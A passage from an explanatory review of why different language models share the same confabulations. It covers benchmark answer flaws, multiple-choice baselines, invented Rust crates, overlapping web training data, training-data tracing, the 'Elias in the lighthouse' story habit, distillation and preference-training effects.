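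### Questions that every model missed

The most extreme agreement comes from questions that every model gets wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024) examined the results of 37 models on MMLU-Pro, a test with more than 12,000 difficult questions. All 37 got the same 160 questions wrong. If the models had chosen among the nine wrong options at random, about 23% of them would have picked the most popular wrong answer to a question. The actual shares were spread fairly evenly between 23% and 100%, which puts the average at about 61%, or 23 of the 37 models.

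Even when every model is wrong, they don't necessarily agree. On some of the 160 questions, their answers were about as scattered as random choices would be. On one question, all 37 models gave the same wrong answer, and on six others, 36 of them did. Bradley found that in six of these seven cases, the official answer was wrong or more than one option was correct. In those six cases, the models agreed because the test was flawed, and their answers were not confabulations.

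*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) describes a possible case of the same kind. It compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 questions from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. All four got the same six questions wrong, and on one of these they all answered D when the official answer was B.

Bradley thinks such flaws are exceptional and most of the official answers are right. But even a few flaws could help explain why more accurate models make more similar errors. Suppose that 3% of a test's official answers are wrong, and that good models give the correct answer to those questions. The models would then all be marked wrong for giving the same answer. These questions would make up less than a tenth of the shared errors of two models that are marked wrong on the same 40% of the test, but nearly a third if the two models are marked wrong on the same 10%.

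Another possible reason, which Kim and colleagues mention, is that more accurate models may tend to choose wrong answers that are closer to the truth. For example, if two models can both rule out the same two of three wrong options, they will both choose the third whenever they err. So although the link between accuracy and matching errors is well established for test scores, it doesn't show that better models share more false beliefs.

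### What multiple choice inflates

Multiple-choice tests inflate agreement between models' wrong answers, partly because the tests offer few options. With three wrong options, two models that both err at random pick the same one a third of the time. Exam writers also try to make the wrong options tempting, and a good one attracts most of the students or language models that don't know the answer.

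Tieman and Markou measured how strongly each question draws models to particular wrong answers. They ran 38 models from 20 providers on ten benchmarks, with five attempts at each question. For each pair of models, they used the other 36 to estimate how often errors fall on each wrong answer. If 70% of the others' errors on a question go to one option, 20% to another and 10% to a third, two errors should match 54% of the time because of the question alone. On benchmarks with fixed options, wrong answers from different models matched up to 3.2 times as often as they would if errors were spread evenly across the wrong options.

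They then compared each pair with this stricter baseline, on a scale where 0 is the expected level of agreement and 1 is complete agreement on wrong answers. The fifth of pairs that produced text in the most similar ways averaged 0.17, and the fifth that differed most averaged 0.09. Some of this agreement above the baseline still comes from questions that are hard for every model. So a large part of the agreement in studies such as Kim's is probably due to the questions rather than to any special similarity between two models.

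Tieman and Markou compared how similarly pairs of models write with how often they give the same wrong answers. They estimated similarity by compressing each pair's replies to 100 unrelated prompts together, since similar texts compress better. Pairs whose replies were less alike in structure shared fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks, but the relationship was modest, with an average correlation of about −0.2.

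A model can also favour one of the options regardless of the question. Bradley took nine reading-comprehension questions, removed the passages needed to answer them, and put each one to GPT-4o 1,200 times with its three options in random order. On three of the nine, the model chose the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time. When he also removed the question and left only the options, its choices were still very uneven. For one set of options it still chose the same option most often, and for another it switched. If the model had been asked to write its own answer, it might never have produced the one it chose so consistently.

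A preference for certain answer letters may also produce false matches. If two models both tend to choose C when unsure, they will often agree without sharing any belief about the subject. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, tested 24 models and rotated the options to see whether patterns in their errors followed the letter or the content. Apart from differences in overall skill, the largest pattern followed the letter, but it depended on a single small model, Llama-3.2-1B. Only a weaker pattern remained without that model. Letter preference is worth controlling for, but it probably doesn't explain much of the agreement among stronger models.

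*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* did control for it, by comparing the share of matching answers with the rate expected by chance, given how often each model chose each letter when it was wrong. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku were both wrong on 15 questions and gave the same wrong answer on 10 of them (67%, against an expected 31%). The difference is unlikely to be chance, though the sample is small. The models also repeated these shared errors consistently when asked again, so they were not one-off guesses.

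*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports an even higher figure. On its multiple-choice benchmark, the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. This seems to be the share of failing models that chose the most common wrong option. If so, it is not comparable with the pairwise rates, which are lower for the same answers. For example, if nine of ten failing models choose one option, that share is 90%, but only 80% of the pairs match. A question that only one model misses would count as 100%.

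### Names that models make up themselves

Computer code allows a test without answer options, because a model can write any package name and researchers can check whether the package exists. Zheng, Guan and Liu (2026), in *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates*, gave 2,794 tasks in the programming language Rust to six models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Opus. Rust packages are called "crates". The models' code referred to crates 48,494 times, and 22% of those references didn't match any crate on the researchers' list.

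Nearly half of these errors involved names that exist in Rust, but as modules, which are parts of a larger library. For example, the code treated "thread", which is part of Rust's standard library, as a separate crate. Of the module errors, 55% appeared in the output of more than one model, compared with 25% of the other errors, in which the name usually matched nothing real. Zheng and colleagues also compared the models in pairs, dividing the number of wrong names that both produced by the number that either produced. The average was 0.44 for module errors and 0.16 for the rest.

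The difference fits the coincidence formula. A standard library contains a limited number of names, and programs use some of them constantly, so there are few names for models to get wrong in this way. An invented crate could have almost any name, so the 25% needs explaining. But the models didn't invent names at random. About 86% of the non-module errors were within five characters of a real crate's name, and a third lacked a hyphen that the real name has, as in "httpresponse" for "http-response". The closeness is weaker evidence than it seems, because short names are often within a few characters of some name in a large registry, but the missing hyphens are a clear regularity.

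The exact percentages warrant caution because two models counted as sharing an error if both produced the same name anywhere in the 2,794 tasks, even if they never did so on the same task. More tasks would therefore tend to produce more shared errors.

The method for finding crate names also seems to have picked up text that isn't a crate name. Five of the ten most frequent "invented" names are ordinary Rust names with a stray "t" in front, such as "thashset" for HashSet and "ttcplistener" for TcpListener. Several models are unlikely to have written these so often, and the "t" looks like it was left over from a tab character, which programmers write as "\t".

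The method also counts names before a double colon as crates, but Rust uses the same notation for types that a program defines. "myenum", one example of an invented crate, is probably such a type. The method would then count shared programming habits as shared confabulation. These problems could affect both kinds of error, so the contrast between 55% and 25% is more informative than either number alone. A cleaner count might change that contrast too.

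*Shared Imagination* reports a similar contrast from a separate test, in which the models wrote questions about invented stories instead of invented concepts. Agreement on direct questions was 54% in both tests. Writing a textbook paragraph first raised it to 86% for concepts, but writing the story first raised it only to 58%. A plausible reason is that many answers about a concept follow from its name or from how such concepts usually work, while a story's details are arbitrary. For example, one question asks what message was hidden in an antique locket, and any of the four options (map coordinates, an old photograph, a secret code or an apology note) would make a reasonable story.

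Whether models converge therefore seems to depend more on how many answers look plausible than on how many are possible. For example, models guessing a code point for the seahorse emoji stayed close to the code points of other recent animals. There are also few plausible candidates when a name follows a convention or an answer fits a familiar type of question, but there are many for a birthday or the title of an obscure dissertation. None of these large studies measured agreement on such arbitrary facts, so the evidence that models' answers about them vary still comes from a few examples, such as the three wrong titles for Kalai's dissertation, and from the arithmetic.

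## Shared web text as a cause

Two models trained on the same web pages could pick up the same mistakes from them. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* lists overlapping training data first among possible explanations for the similar forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, ahead of similar post-training and similar architecture. How well overlapping data explains shared confabulations depends on how much text the models share and whether that text contains the false claims.

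### What developers disclose

Common Crawl is an archive of web pages that anyone can download. *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data* (Baack, 2024) argues that it has become a foundation of language model development. According to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), 60% of the training mix for OpenAI's GPT-3 came from a filtered copy of Common Crawl, and the rest came from a collection of linked web pages, two collections of books and English Wikipedia. *Common Corpus* (2025) describes nearly all later models as products of the same approach.

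Recent disclosures exist mostly because of the European Union's AI Act, which requires developers to publish a summary of what they trained a model on. Regulators began enforcing it in August 2026. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) names only one dataset, Common Crawl, and describes the rest by type, including reference works, scientific material and source code. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, names Common Crawl and mentions datasets from GitHub and Hugging Face, as well as "acquired physical texts", presumably books. NVIDIA's much longer list for its Nemotron 3 models includes Common Crawl, Wikimedia (the organisation behind Wikipedia), Stack Exchange and Reddit.

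Other companies disclose less. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) names no dataset for Gemini 3 Pro. Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) names none for Muse Spark, although it mentions public posts from Facebook and Instagram. DeepSeek describes the public data behind its V4 models only as publicly available information on the internet. Marie Haynes quotes a court document stating that Google pre-trains Gemini on the Google Common Corpus, its own collection of scraped pages. Google's crawlers and Common Crawl's visit the same public web, so Gemini could have learned from many of the same pages as GPT-6 Astra even if the two companies used no dataset in common.

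A source's absence from a developer's list is weak evidence that the developer didn't use it. The official form only requires developers to name large public datasets, meaning those that exceed 3% of the public data of that type. Wikipedia is tiny compared with the more than 10 trillion tokens of text that GPT-6 Astra was trained on, so OpenAI could have used all of Wikipedia without having to list it.

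Common Crawl consists of separate snapshots taken at different times, and most developers don't specify which ones they used, according to AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). Outsiders therefore know that several leading models learned from Common Crawl, but can't work out which pages any two of them share. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a later count, lists 80 summaries and another 46 models that seemed to need one.

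### How much of the text is the same

Researchers can directly measure the overlap between public collections. In *Mix, MinHash, and Match*, Alrashed and Orabona (2025) merged the main public web collections in Arabic, Turkish and Hindi, then kept one document from each group of near-duplicates. This removed 41% of the tokens in Arabic, 45% in Turkish and 42% in Hindi. About 30% of the remaining Arabic text had appeared in at least two of the seven collections. The share was a third in Turkish and slightly more in Hindi, so most of the distinct text was in only one collection.

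Alrashed and Orabona treat a page's appearance in several collections as independent votes for its quality. This overstates the independence of the votes, since one team can build its collection from another's. CulturaX, for example, comes partly from the multilingual version of C4, an older collection drawn from Common Crawl. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026) reports that 58% of C4's Tamil text also appears in CulturaX, but only 7% of CulturaX's Tamil text appears in C4. The percentages differ mainly because CulturaX is much larger, so the percentage of overlap between two collections depends on which one it is a share of.

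These figures don't cover English, the main language of most large models. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) searched several English collections for documents with identical text and found that overlaps among three or more collections made up less than 1% of any of them. But exact comparison can miss nearly all shared text, because if two teams clean the same page differently, a single leftover menu item prevents a match. The English part of multilingual C4 is only about ten times the size of the original C4 and was drawn from a larger pool that included the same crawl data, yet exact copies of C4 documents made up just 0.04% of it.

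Filtering also creates differences, so two developers who both start with Common Crawl may train on rather different text. *Nemotron-CC* (2024) applied two popular quality filters to the same Common Crawl snapshot. Of the 1,000 websites that contributed most to each result, only 368 were on both lists.

Document overlap is only a rough guide to shared errors. Suppose 1,000 web pages answer a question and 700 of them give the same wrong answer. If one developer trains on a random half of the pages and another trains on the other half, the two models have no page in common. But about 70% of the pages in each half are wrong, so both models will probably learn the wrong answer as the more likely one. Two models could also share 90% of their text and still differ about a fact that appears only in the other 10%. Shared errors depend on whether the same claim appears in both sets of text, and nobody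 has measured that across the training data of the leading models.

### Misconceptions that many people hold

The simplest way for a model to learn a falsehood is from text written by people who believe it. TruthfulQA, a test that Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans published in 2021, has 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a popular misconception, such as the belief that cracking one's knuckles causes arthritis. The best model they tested answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for people.

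Larger models generally did worse, which was unusual. Lin and colleagues attributed this to imitation, since a model that better predicts what people write also reproduces their mistakes more faithfully. To check this, they changed a few words in each question so that no misconception applied. Larger models did better on those versions, so the question format is unlikely to explain their worse results on the originals. The 58% figure is less informative, since the researchers chose many of the questions because GPT-3 had answered them incorrectly.

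Later models did much better on the test, apparently because of post-training. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 scored only slightly higher than GPT-3.5 before it was trained on human feedback, and much higher afterwards. Many web pages correct famous misconceptions, so a model can learn both the error and the correction, and post-training can make it more likely to give the correction. The test's questions and answers have also been online since 2021, so a high score today may partly reflect memorisation. A high score is also poor evidence about misconceptions that nobody has listed.

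The seahorse emoji doesn't exist, but many people had written that they remembered it. Few had written that they were mistaken, so a model had little training text that contradicted the error.

### One error that spread by copying

A single mistake can put a falsehood into many documents, even if few people believe it. The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" sounds like a laboratory method but means nothing. *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masr, 2025) traces it to two unrelated accidents. In the 1950s, the journal *Bacteriological Reviews* printed two papers in columns. Decades later, software that digitised them read straight across the page and joined "vegetative" in one column to "electron microscopy" in the next. In 2017 and 2019, the phrase appeared in the English abstracts and captions of two Iranian papers. The Farsi words for "scanning"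 and "vegetative" differ by one dot, so this was probably a mistranslation of "scanning electron microscopy", which is a real method.

According to Retraction Watch (2025), a Russian chemist noticed the phrase in a published paper and flagged it online in November 2022. The publisher Elsevier at first defended its use in a different paper, saying it was short for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures". By April 2025, Snoswell and colleagues had counted 22 papers that contained the phrase.

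Snoswell and colleagues tested whether language models had learned the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" by giving several models passages from the original papers and looking at how each continued them. GPT-3 consistently produced the phrase, but the older models GPT-2 and BERT didn't. The error was still there in later models from two companies, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5. The researchers then compared what is known about the models' training data and concluded that Common Crawl was the most likely source.

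That conclusion is plausible, since OpenAI trained GPT-3 largely on Common Crawl, which it didn't use for GPT-2. But GPT-3 is also more than a hundred times larger than GPT-2 and can memorise far more, so it might have reproduced the phrase when GPT-2 couldn't, even if both were trained on it. The test also measures only whether a model reproduces its training text. A model that correctly continues a badly scanned page might still answer "no" if someone asked whether the method exists.

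The phrase is much better evidence of copying than the seahorse, however, because almost nothing about microscopes would lead anyone to guess it. Still, the scan and the mistranslation produced it separately, so an odd match is strong evidence of a common source but not proof.

It is also unclear in this case how much the models contributed to the phrase's spread. The paper that the chemist flagged was published before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late November 2022, so the phrase must have come from translation, an older tool or other papers.

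### Words that often occur together

A model may also give a false answer that appears nowhere in its training text. If the text doesn't contain the fact, or the model hasn't retained it, the words of the question still make some answers more probable than others. A model asked who taught an obscure Norwegian composer might name Edvard Grieg simply because "Norwegian composer" and "Grieg" often occur together. The Rust models that treated "thread" as a separate package may have made this kind of error, since programmers constantly write that word where a package name could go.

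Cheongwoong Kang and Jaesik Choi tested this in *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2023), using open models whose training text they could search. They counted how often the subject of a fact and its correct answer appeared together. The models struggled to recall facts when the two rarely did, and tended to prefer words that appeared with the subject more often. Larger models had the same bias, and so did models the researchers had trained further on the facts. The counts can't fully separate association from knowledge, because two names that often appear together also appear more often in sentences that state how they are connected. The wrong answers are better evidence of association, because a model could give them even if no sentence in its training text stated them.

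This kind of error needs the least overlap between training sets. Suppose that Grieg's name appears in 30% of all passages that mention a Norwegian composer, and the next most common name in 10%. If two models each learn from a different random 1,000 of these passages, Grieg will almost always come first in both samples, because a gap of 20 percentage points is about ten times the typical sampling error. Two models trained on entirely different web pages can therefore learn the same associations and so give the same wrong answer.

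### Tracing a claim to the training text

Researchers can search a model's full training data to find out whether it copied a claim, but only if the data is public, as it is for OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. For commercial models, outsiders have to rely on indirect tests such as Snoswell's.

The search engine infini-gram makes exact search fast by sorting every position in the text alphabetically by the words that follow it. All the places where "the space needle was built" occurs are next to each other in the index, like words with the same first letters in a dictionary, and the length of that stretch is the number of occurrences. If the phrase doesn't occur, the lookup finds where it would have been. One of the two entries next to that place starts with the longest opening part of the phrase that occurs anywhere in the text, so the same lookup finds that too.

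Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, used this to build a tool that compares a model's reply with 4.6 trillion tokens of training text in about four and a half seconds. It works as follows:

1. Starting from each token of the reply, the tool finds the longest passage that also occurs word for word in the training data. It drops passages that lie inside longer ones, and doesn't allow a passage to run on past the end of a sentence.
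2. It keeps the passages made up of the rarest words, about one for every 20 tokens of the reply.
3. For each of these, it retrieves up to ten documents that contain it, and ranks them by how relevant they are to the whole conversation.

In one example, OLMo wrote that the Space Needle "was built for the 1962 World Fair". The tool found the same words in the training data and displayed the documents, most of which come with a link to the original web page, so a user can judge whether the page is reliable. Liu and colleagues warn that a matching document is not necessarily the cause of the answer. OLMo probably learned about the Space Needle from many pages with different wording, and might have written the same sentence without that document.

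A missing match doesn't show that the model inferred the claim, either, because exact search can miss a source that says the same thing in different words. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) illustrates this with computer code. When the researchers renamed variables and functions, OLMoTrace could still find the source of very short snippets. On longer ones, it scored 30 to 45 percentage points lower than a rival method on a measure of how highly each tool ranked the true source. Every changed name broke the match, and the short fragments remaining occurred in many unrelated documents.

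A search for exact wording can also miss facts stated in ordinary sentences. A model may have read "Seattle put up the Space Needle for its 1962 fair", the same fact in German, or a page that names the tower in one sentence and gives the date in the next. OLMoTrace also displays only a selection of matches, so anyone who wants to establish that a claim is absent has to search the full index for many possible wordings. Even then, the claim may appear in a wording they didn't try.

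Influence functions address the question of cause more directly. They estimate how an answer's probability would change if a given document counted slightly more in training. In simplified form,

influence of document d on answer a ≈ ∇log p(a)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇log p(d)

Here ∇log p(d) is the change in the model's weights that would most quickly make the document more likely, and ∇log p(a) is the corresponding change for the answer. If the two point in similar directions, learning the document also makes the answer more likely, even if they share no wording. H⁻¹ adjusts for how firmly training holds different combinations of weights in place.

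Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method to models with up to 52 billion weights in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023). One example was the prompt "The first President of the United States was", completed with "George Washington". Sentences that mentioned the office before Washington had a strong influence on the answer. When the researchers reversed the order, the influence fell to almost nothing, although the sentences stated the same fact. A page can therefore contain a claim without having much influence on whether a model makes it.

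Influence can also come from pages that don't contain the claim. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024), Tyler Chang and colleagues at Google used a related method on an eight-billion-weight model and more than 160 billion tokens of training text. Their method was best at finding documents that affected the model's answers, but ordinary keyword search was better at finding documents that stated the fact. Many of the influential documents did state it, but others only made a certain kind of answer, or a common name, more probable in general. If the documents that influenced a confabulation were mainly of this second kind, that would point to association or inference, whereas pages that make the false claim would point to copying.

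These results are estimates that take a lot of computation to produce. Liu and colleagues consider influence functions impractical for trillions of tokens, the scale of every leading model's training data. Influence functions are also less useful for a claim that appears on thousands of pages, because no single page then makes much difference.

### Training models on separate text

Researchers could test the effect of shared text directly by training pairs of otherwise identical models on different text and counting how often both models in a pair give the same wrong answer. For comparison, they would need pairs trained on the same text in different random orders. If shared text is the main cause of matching errors, the pairs trained on different text should make far fewer of them. All the models would need to be about equally accurate, since more accurate models tend to make more similar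 errors. No such experiment seems to have been published.

A developer could test whether shared web text is a cause by training one model on filtered web pages and another on text that is in the public domain or openly licensed. *Common Corpus* and *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) are both large collections of the second kind. Researchers would first have to remove any text that appears in both training sets, such as Wikipedia.

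Some existing models would allow a cheaper, partial test. *SmolLM2* (2025) describes two models trained on 350 billion tokens each, one from the web collection FineWeb-Edu and the other from DCLM. The FineWeb-Edu model scored higher on school-type exams and the DCLM model on tests of everyday reasoning, so the choice of text affected which questions they got right. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) also announces the release of the models trained for its dataset comparisons. Anyone could put the same questions to models like these and compare the wrong answers. But FineWeb-Edu and DCLM both come from Common Crawl, so frequent matches would be hard to interpret.

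Separate documents can contain the same misconceptions, as the example of the 1,000 pages shows. If models trained on no shared pages still agreed, researchers would therefore have to search both sets of text for each false claim before ruling out copying. A cleaner test would be to plant an invented falsehood in one model's training text and leave it out of the other's. If only the first model repeated it, the cause would be the text. If both gave the same false answer, the second must have arrived at it without reading it.

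## Shared fine-tuning data and models trained on other models' output

Different developers can also use the same text for post-training. These collections are tiny compared with the web, and models wrote many of the answers in them, so one model's habit can end up in the training data of another company's model. The best-documented case comes from fiction writing, where two researchers traced a habit shared by several models to the data used to train one of them.

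### Elias in the lighthouse

In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) asked four models for stories without specifying a topic. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4 Mini and a small version of OLMo 3. Each model received five almost identical requests, such as "Write a story" and "Tell me a story", 1,000 times each, for a total of 20,000 stories.

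Another model then listed the first names, settings and professions in each story. Hamilton and Mimno kept the words that at least two of the four models had used, then applied a statistical cut-off to select the most common. At least one of the eleven remaining words appeared in 88.3% of the stories. "Lighthouse" was in 51.2% of the stories, "keeper" in 48.1%, "Elias" in 26.5%, "Mara" in 16.7% and "Elara" in 13.1%. The other six words were professions, such as clockmaker and librarian. Gizmodo's *Why Do Chatbots Keep Telling Stories About Someone Named 'Elias Thorne'?* reported that Elias the lighthouse keeper appeared in two thirds of the stories, but that figure covers stories with any of the words "Elias", "lighthouse" and "keeper".

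The models agreed on the lighthouse much more than on the name of the person in it. These are the rates per million words of each model's stories:

| Word | Claude | Gemini | GPT | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lighthouse | 9,012 | 3,868 | 1,328 | 1,959 |
| Elias | 9 | 10,752 | 899 | 893 |
| Mara | 48 | 0.5 | 10,718 | 85 |
| Elara | 3 | 153 | 110 | 6,626 |

OLMo's training data is public, so Hamilton and Mimno could look for the source there. They also counted the words in 2,700 English novels published between 2007 and 2021. The rates are again per million words:

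| Word | Novels | Web fiction (pre-training) | Post-training stories | OLMo's own stories | All four models' stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 | 893 | 2,428 |
| Elara | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 | 6,626 | 1,221 |
| lighthouse | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 | 1,959 | 3,005 |

"Elias" is about 900 times as common in the four models' stories as in the novels, and it is nearly as rare in web fiction as in novels. So the frequency of these words in web text doesn't explain why the models use them so often. Their frequency in post-training stories is closer to the models', but still far lower. OLMo provides the fairest comparison, because outsiders can't search the data the other three models learned from. OLMo wrote "Elias" 17 times as often as the stories in its post-training data do, "Elara" about 60 times as often and "lighthouse" nearly 200 times as often.

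Of the 78,958 stories in OLMo's post-training data, only 3,053 contain any of the eleven words. The share rises with each stage, from 3.0% of stories in the example answers to 8.0% in the preference comparisons (counting only the preferred reply) and 10.9% in the reinforcement learning data. The total probably overstates the number of stories in the lighthouse style. One of the eleven words is "mayor", which is about as common in the post-training stories as in published novels, so some stories may be counted only because they mention a mayor.

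A small set of examples therefore seems to have had a very large effect. But much of the post-training fiction is fan fiction about existing characters, and someone who types only "Write a story" hasn't asked for those characters. The most relevant figure is the share of answers to such bare requests that feature a lighthouse, which Hamilton and Mimno don't report. They did find the lighthouse stories concentrated among generic fiction, so the share could be well above 4%. In that case, OLMo amplified the habit less than the word counts suggest.

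Hamilton and Mimno speculate that developers train models to avoid copyrighted characters and adult content, both common in the post-training stories, and that this leaves harmless lighthouse keepers. They leave this to future work. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) calls the study an "end-to-end attribution" of the pattern to its source documents, which is too strong, because the study found documents that match the habit but didn't test whether they caused it. Hamilton and Mimno published the documents' identifiers, so someone could repeat OLMo's post-training without those documents and check whether the model still writes about lighthouses.

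### WildChat and the "virus" account

Hamilton gave the news site 404 Media a more specific explanation, quoted in *Chatbots Keep Telling Stories About Lighthouse Keeper 'Elias Thorne'* (Cole, 2026). He said the style spread from WildChat, a public collection of a million real conversations with an early ChatGPT, 166 of which contain the name "Elias". According to him, models trained on WildChat copied the style, and developers then used those models to generate newer datasets.

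The paper's figures only partly support this. Datasets derived from WildChat supply three quarters of the stories in OLMo's post-training data, but only 2.6% of those stories contain one of the eleven words (a count in the paper's text works out to 3.0%). The share is 20.4% in a dataset of exercises in following several instructions at once, and 13.8% in the much smaller UltraFeedback dataset. The WildChat datasets still account for at least half of all the stories with these words because they supply so many stories.

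The low percentage doesn't rule out Hamilton's explanation, since each round of copying could make the style more concentrated. That would require models trained on WildChat to have generated the denser datasets, and Hamilton and Mimno don't trace where those datasets came from. The names are a bigger problem for the explanation, because if one source had spread "Elias" to all four models, it would be strange for Gemini to write it more than a thousand times as often as Claude does. The lighthouse is more likely to have come from a shared source, but it is also an easy choice for a gentle story about nobody in particular, so several models could have produced it independently.

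In a clearer case, one model's invention passed into others. *The Ghost Couple* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) describes earlier work on models fine-tuned on synthetic text from Claude Sonnet. Brzozowski and colleagues compared these models' output probabilities to recover what they had learned, and "Dr. Elena Rodriguez", Claude's default fictional expert at the time, kept turning up in five unrelated subject areas. Because the source of the training text was known, the inference that the name came from Claude is much safer than the similar inference about Elias.

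### Learning another model's mistakes

Training one model to imitate another is called distillation. In the simplest version, the developer collects the teacher's written answers and trains the student to predict them, just as in any other fine-tuning. If the developer also has the teacher's probabilities, the student can learn from those, often alongside the correct answers:

loss = (1 − α) × (error against the correct answer) + α × (difference from the teacher's probabilities)

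Training reduces this total, and α sets how much the teacher counts. When α is 1, as it effectively is when a developer trains on unchecked answers, the loss treats the teacher's mistakes the same way as its correct answers. If the teacher's output includes the claim that a seahorse emoji exists, the student gets a lower loss for repeating it. The theoretical paper *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification* (2026) analyses how a student can keep getting closer to its teacher without getting any closer to the truth.

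Two companies' models could agree in this way even if neither had learned from the other. If both had learned from a third model that usually gave the same wrong answer when it was wrong, they would usually give that answer when they were wrong too.

Experiments show that errors can pass from teacher models to their students, though less reliably than the formula might suggest. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, 2025) trained more than 4,000 small models on images, audio and text, and compared each student with two controls. One control started from the same weights but learned without a teacher, and the other learned from a "teacher" that gave every answer the same probability. Students often resembled their teachers only slightly more than the controls did. Where the resemblance was substantial, it tended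 to rise more on the questions the teacher got wrong than on those it got right.

Mason-Williams and colleagues call this a bias towards passing on errors, but part of it may be arithmetic. When a teacher is right, a model trained without it will usually be right too, so learning from the teacher can add little agreement. It can add far more when the teacher is wrong. The reason hardly matters to anyone who uses agreement as evidence, because the student is still more likely to repeat the teacher's mistakes. The text models in the study were tiny and trained on Shakespeare, so the size of the effect may not carry over to commercial assistants.

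*ErrOPD* (2026) planted a single error in a teacher model by training it to write lists of item IDs in which the seventh was sometimes a particular made-up ten-character string. The teacher wrote that string in 18.5% of its samples, while the student model never wrote it before distillation. During distillation, the student wrote its own lists and learned from the probabilities that the teacher gave to each token. Afterward, the student gave an ID that was nowhere in its input in 12.3% of samples when the difference between the two models was measured by forward KL divergence, and in none when it was measured by reverse KL divergence.

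Forward KL penalises a student for giving too little probability to anything the teacher sometimes writes, whereas reverse KL mainly penalises it for writing what the teacher wouldn't. If the teacher makes an error 18.5% of the time, a student that never makes it gets an infinite penalty under forward KL but only about 0.2 under reverse KL. Reverse KL presumably wouldn't protect a student from an error that the teacher makes nearly every time, because avoiding it would mean departing from the teacher's usual answer.

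Most of the false IDs the student wrote were not the planted one, and only 3.6% of samples had an ID that began with the same three characters. The student had learned to make up an ID at that point in the list much more than it had learned which ID to make up. *Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) similarly hypothesizes that, on factual questions, reinforcement learning makes teachers guess too confidently and distillation passes this overconfidence to the student. A student that picked up only its teacher's tendency to guess would confabulate more often, but wouldn't necessarily give the same answers.

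Developers can discard the teacher's wrong answers, which should stop most specific errors from passing to the student but may not stop habits. *Imprinting* (2026), whose subtitle states that distillation "can shift student behavior", used teachers trained either to accept or to avoid harm. The students saw only the teachers' correct answers to science and reasoning questions, with no harmful requests or refusals among them. The study concerns behaviour towards harmful requests, but a false belief about one fact may be less likely to pass through unrelated correct answers.

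### How preference training narrows the range of answers

Copying can explain where a model got "Elias", but not why it uses that name so often. Mozo Quesada and colleagues had 20 models write 44,782 stories in four languages. Typically, 21% to 23% of a model's named characters shared its most common name. When the researchers told each model to avoid its 20 most common names, the top name's share fell to 8%, but new names took over from the old ones. Google's Gemma 3, for example, switched from "Tiber" to "Hemlock". The tendency to settle on a few names therefore doesn't depend on any particular name in the training data.

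Preference training, the part of post-training that uses comparisons between replies, is a likely reason. It makes the preferred kind of reply more probable while holding the model fairly close to its earlier behaviour. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) proves that the result can greatly exaggerate a majority preference. For two possible replies, A and B, under the standard method,

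P(A)/P(B) after = P(A)/P(B) before × (share who prefer A / share who prefer B)^(1/β)

where β sets how firmly training holds the model to its earlier behaviour. Suppose a model gives A and B equally often and 60% of people prefer A. With β at 0.1, a common setting, the ratio becomes 1.5 to the power of ten, or about 58 to 1. The model now gives A 98% of the time.

By the coincidence formula, two models that each chose A 60% of the time would give the same reply 52% of the time. If training raised both to about 98%, they would match about 97% of the time. If it instead pushed the second model equally far towards B, they would match only about 3% of the time. Narrowing makes models agree only if it pushes them the same way, which would explain why Gemini produces the name Elias so often and GPT produces Mara.

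*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites a finding that people tend to prefer replies that a model already rated as probable before preference training, even when the alternatives are equally correct. Models trained on similar web text will rate similar replies as probable, so preference training should push them towards the same typical answers. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) found that post-trained models from two families, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, wrote more predictable stories than their base models did. Preference training wasn't always the reason, since Zephyr's stories became about a quarter less surprising to an outside model after training on example answers, and preference training added nothing to that. The trained models of the two families also largely agreed on which stories were predictable, with correlations of 0.68 and 0.80, and the paper attributes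 much of this to a shared chatbot style.

Different models also write stories with similar plots. Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, gave ten models writing prompts from Reddit. Human judges read one model's story and decided which of two other stories, one by a different model and one by a person, had the more similar narrative. They chose the other model's story 91% of the time, although this rests on only 28 comparisons with two judges each. Automated judgments on a much larger sample pointed the same way.

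For factual questions, most of the evidence concerns one model repeating itself. In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) asked a post-trained model each of 790 TruthfulQA questions ten times. On 40% of the questions, all ten replies were so similar in wording that they counted as one answer. In a comparison using Qwen3-14B, this happened on 1.0% of questions before post-training and 28.5% after. The real change may be smaller, because base models often ramble, which makes their replies look more varied even when the answer is the same.

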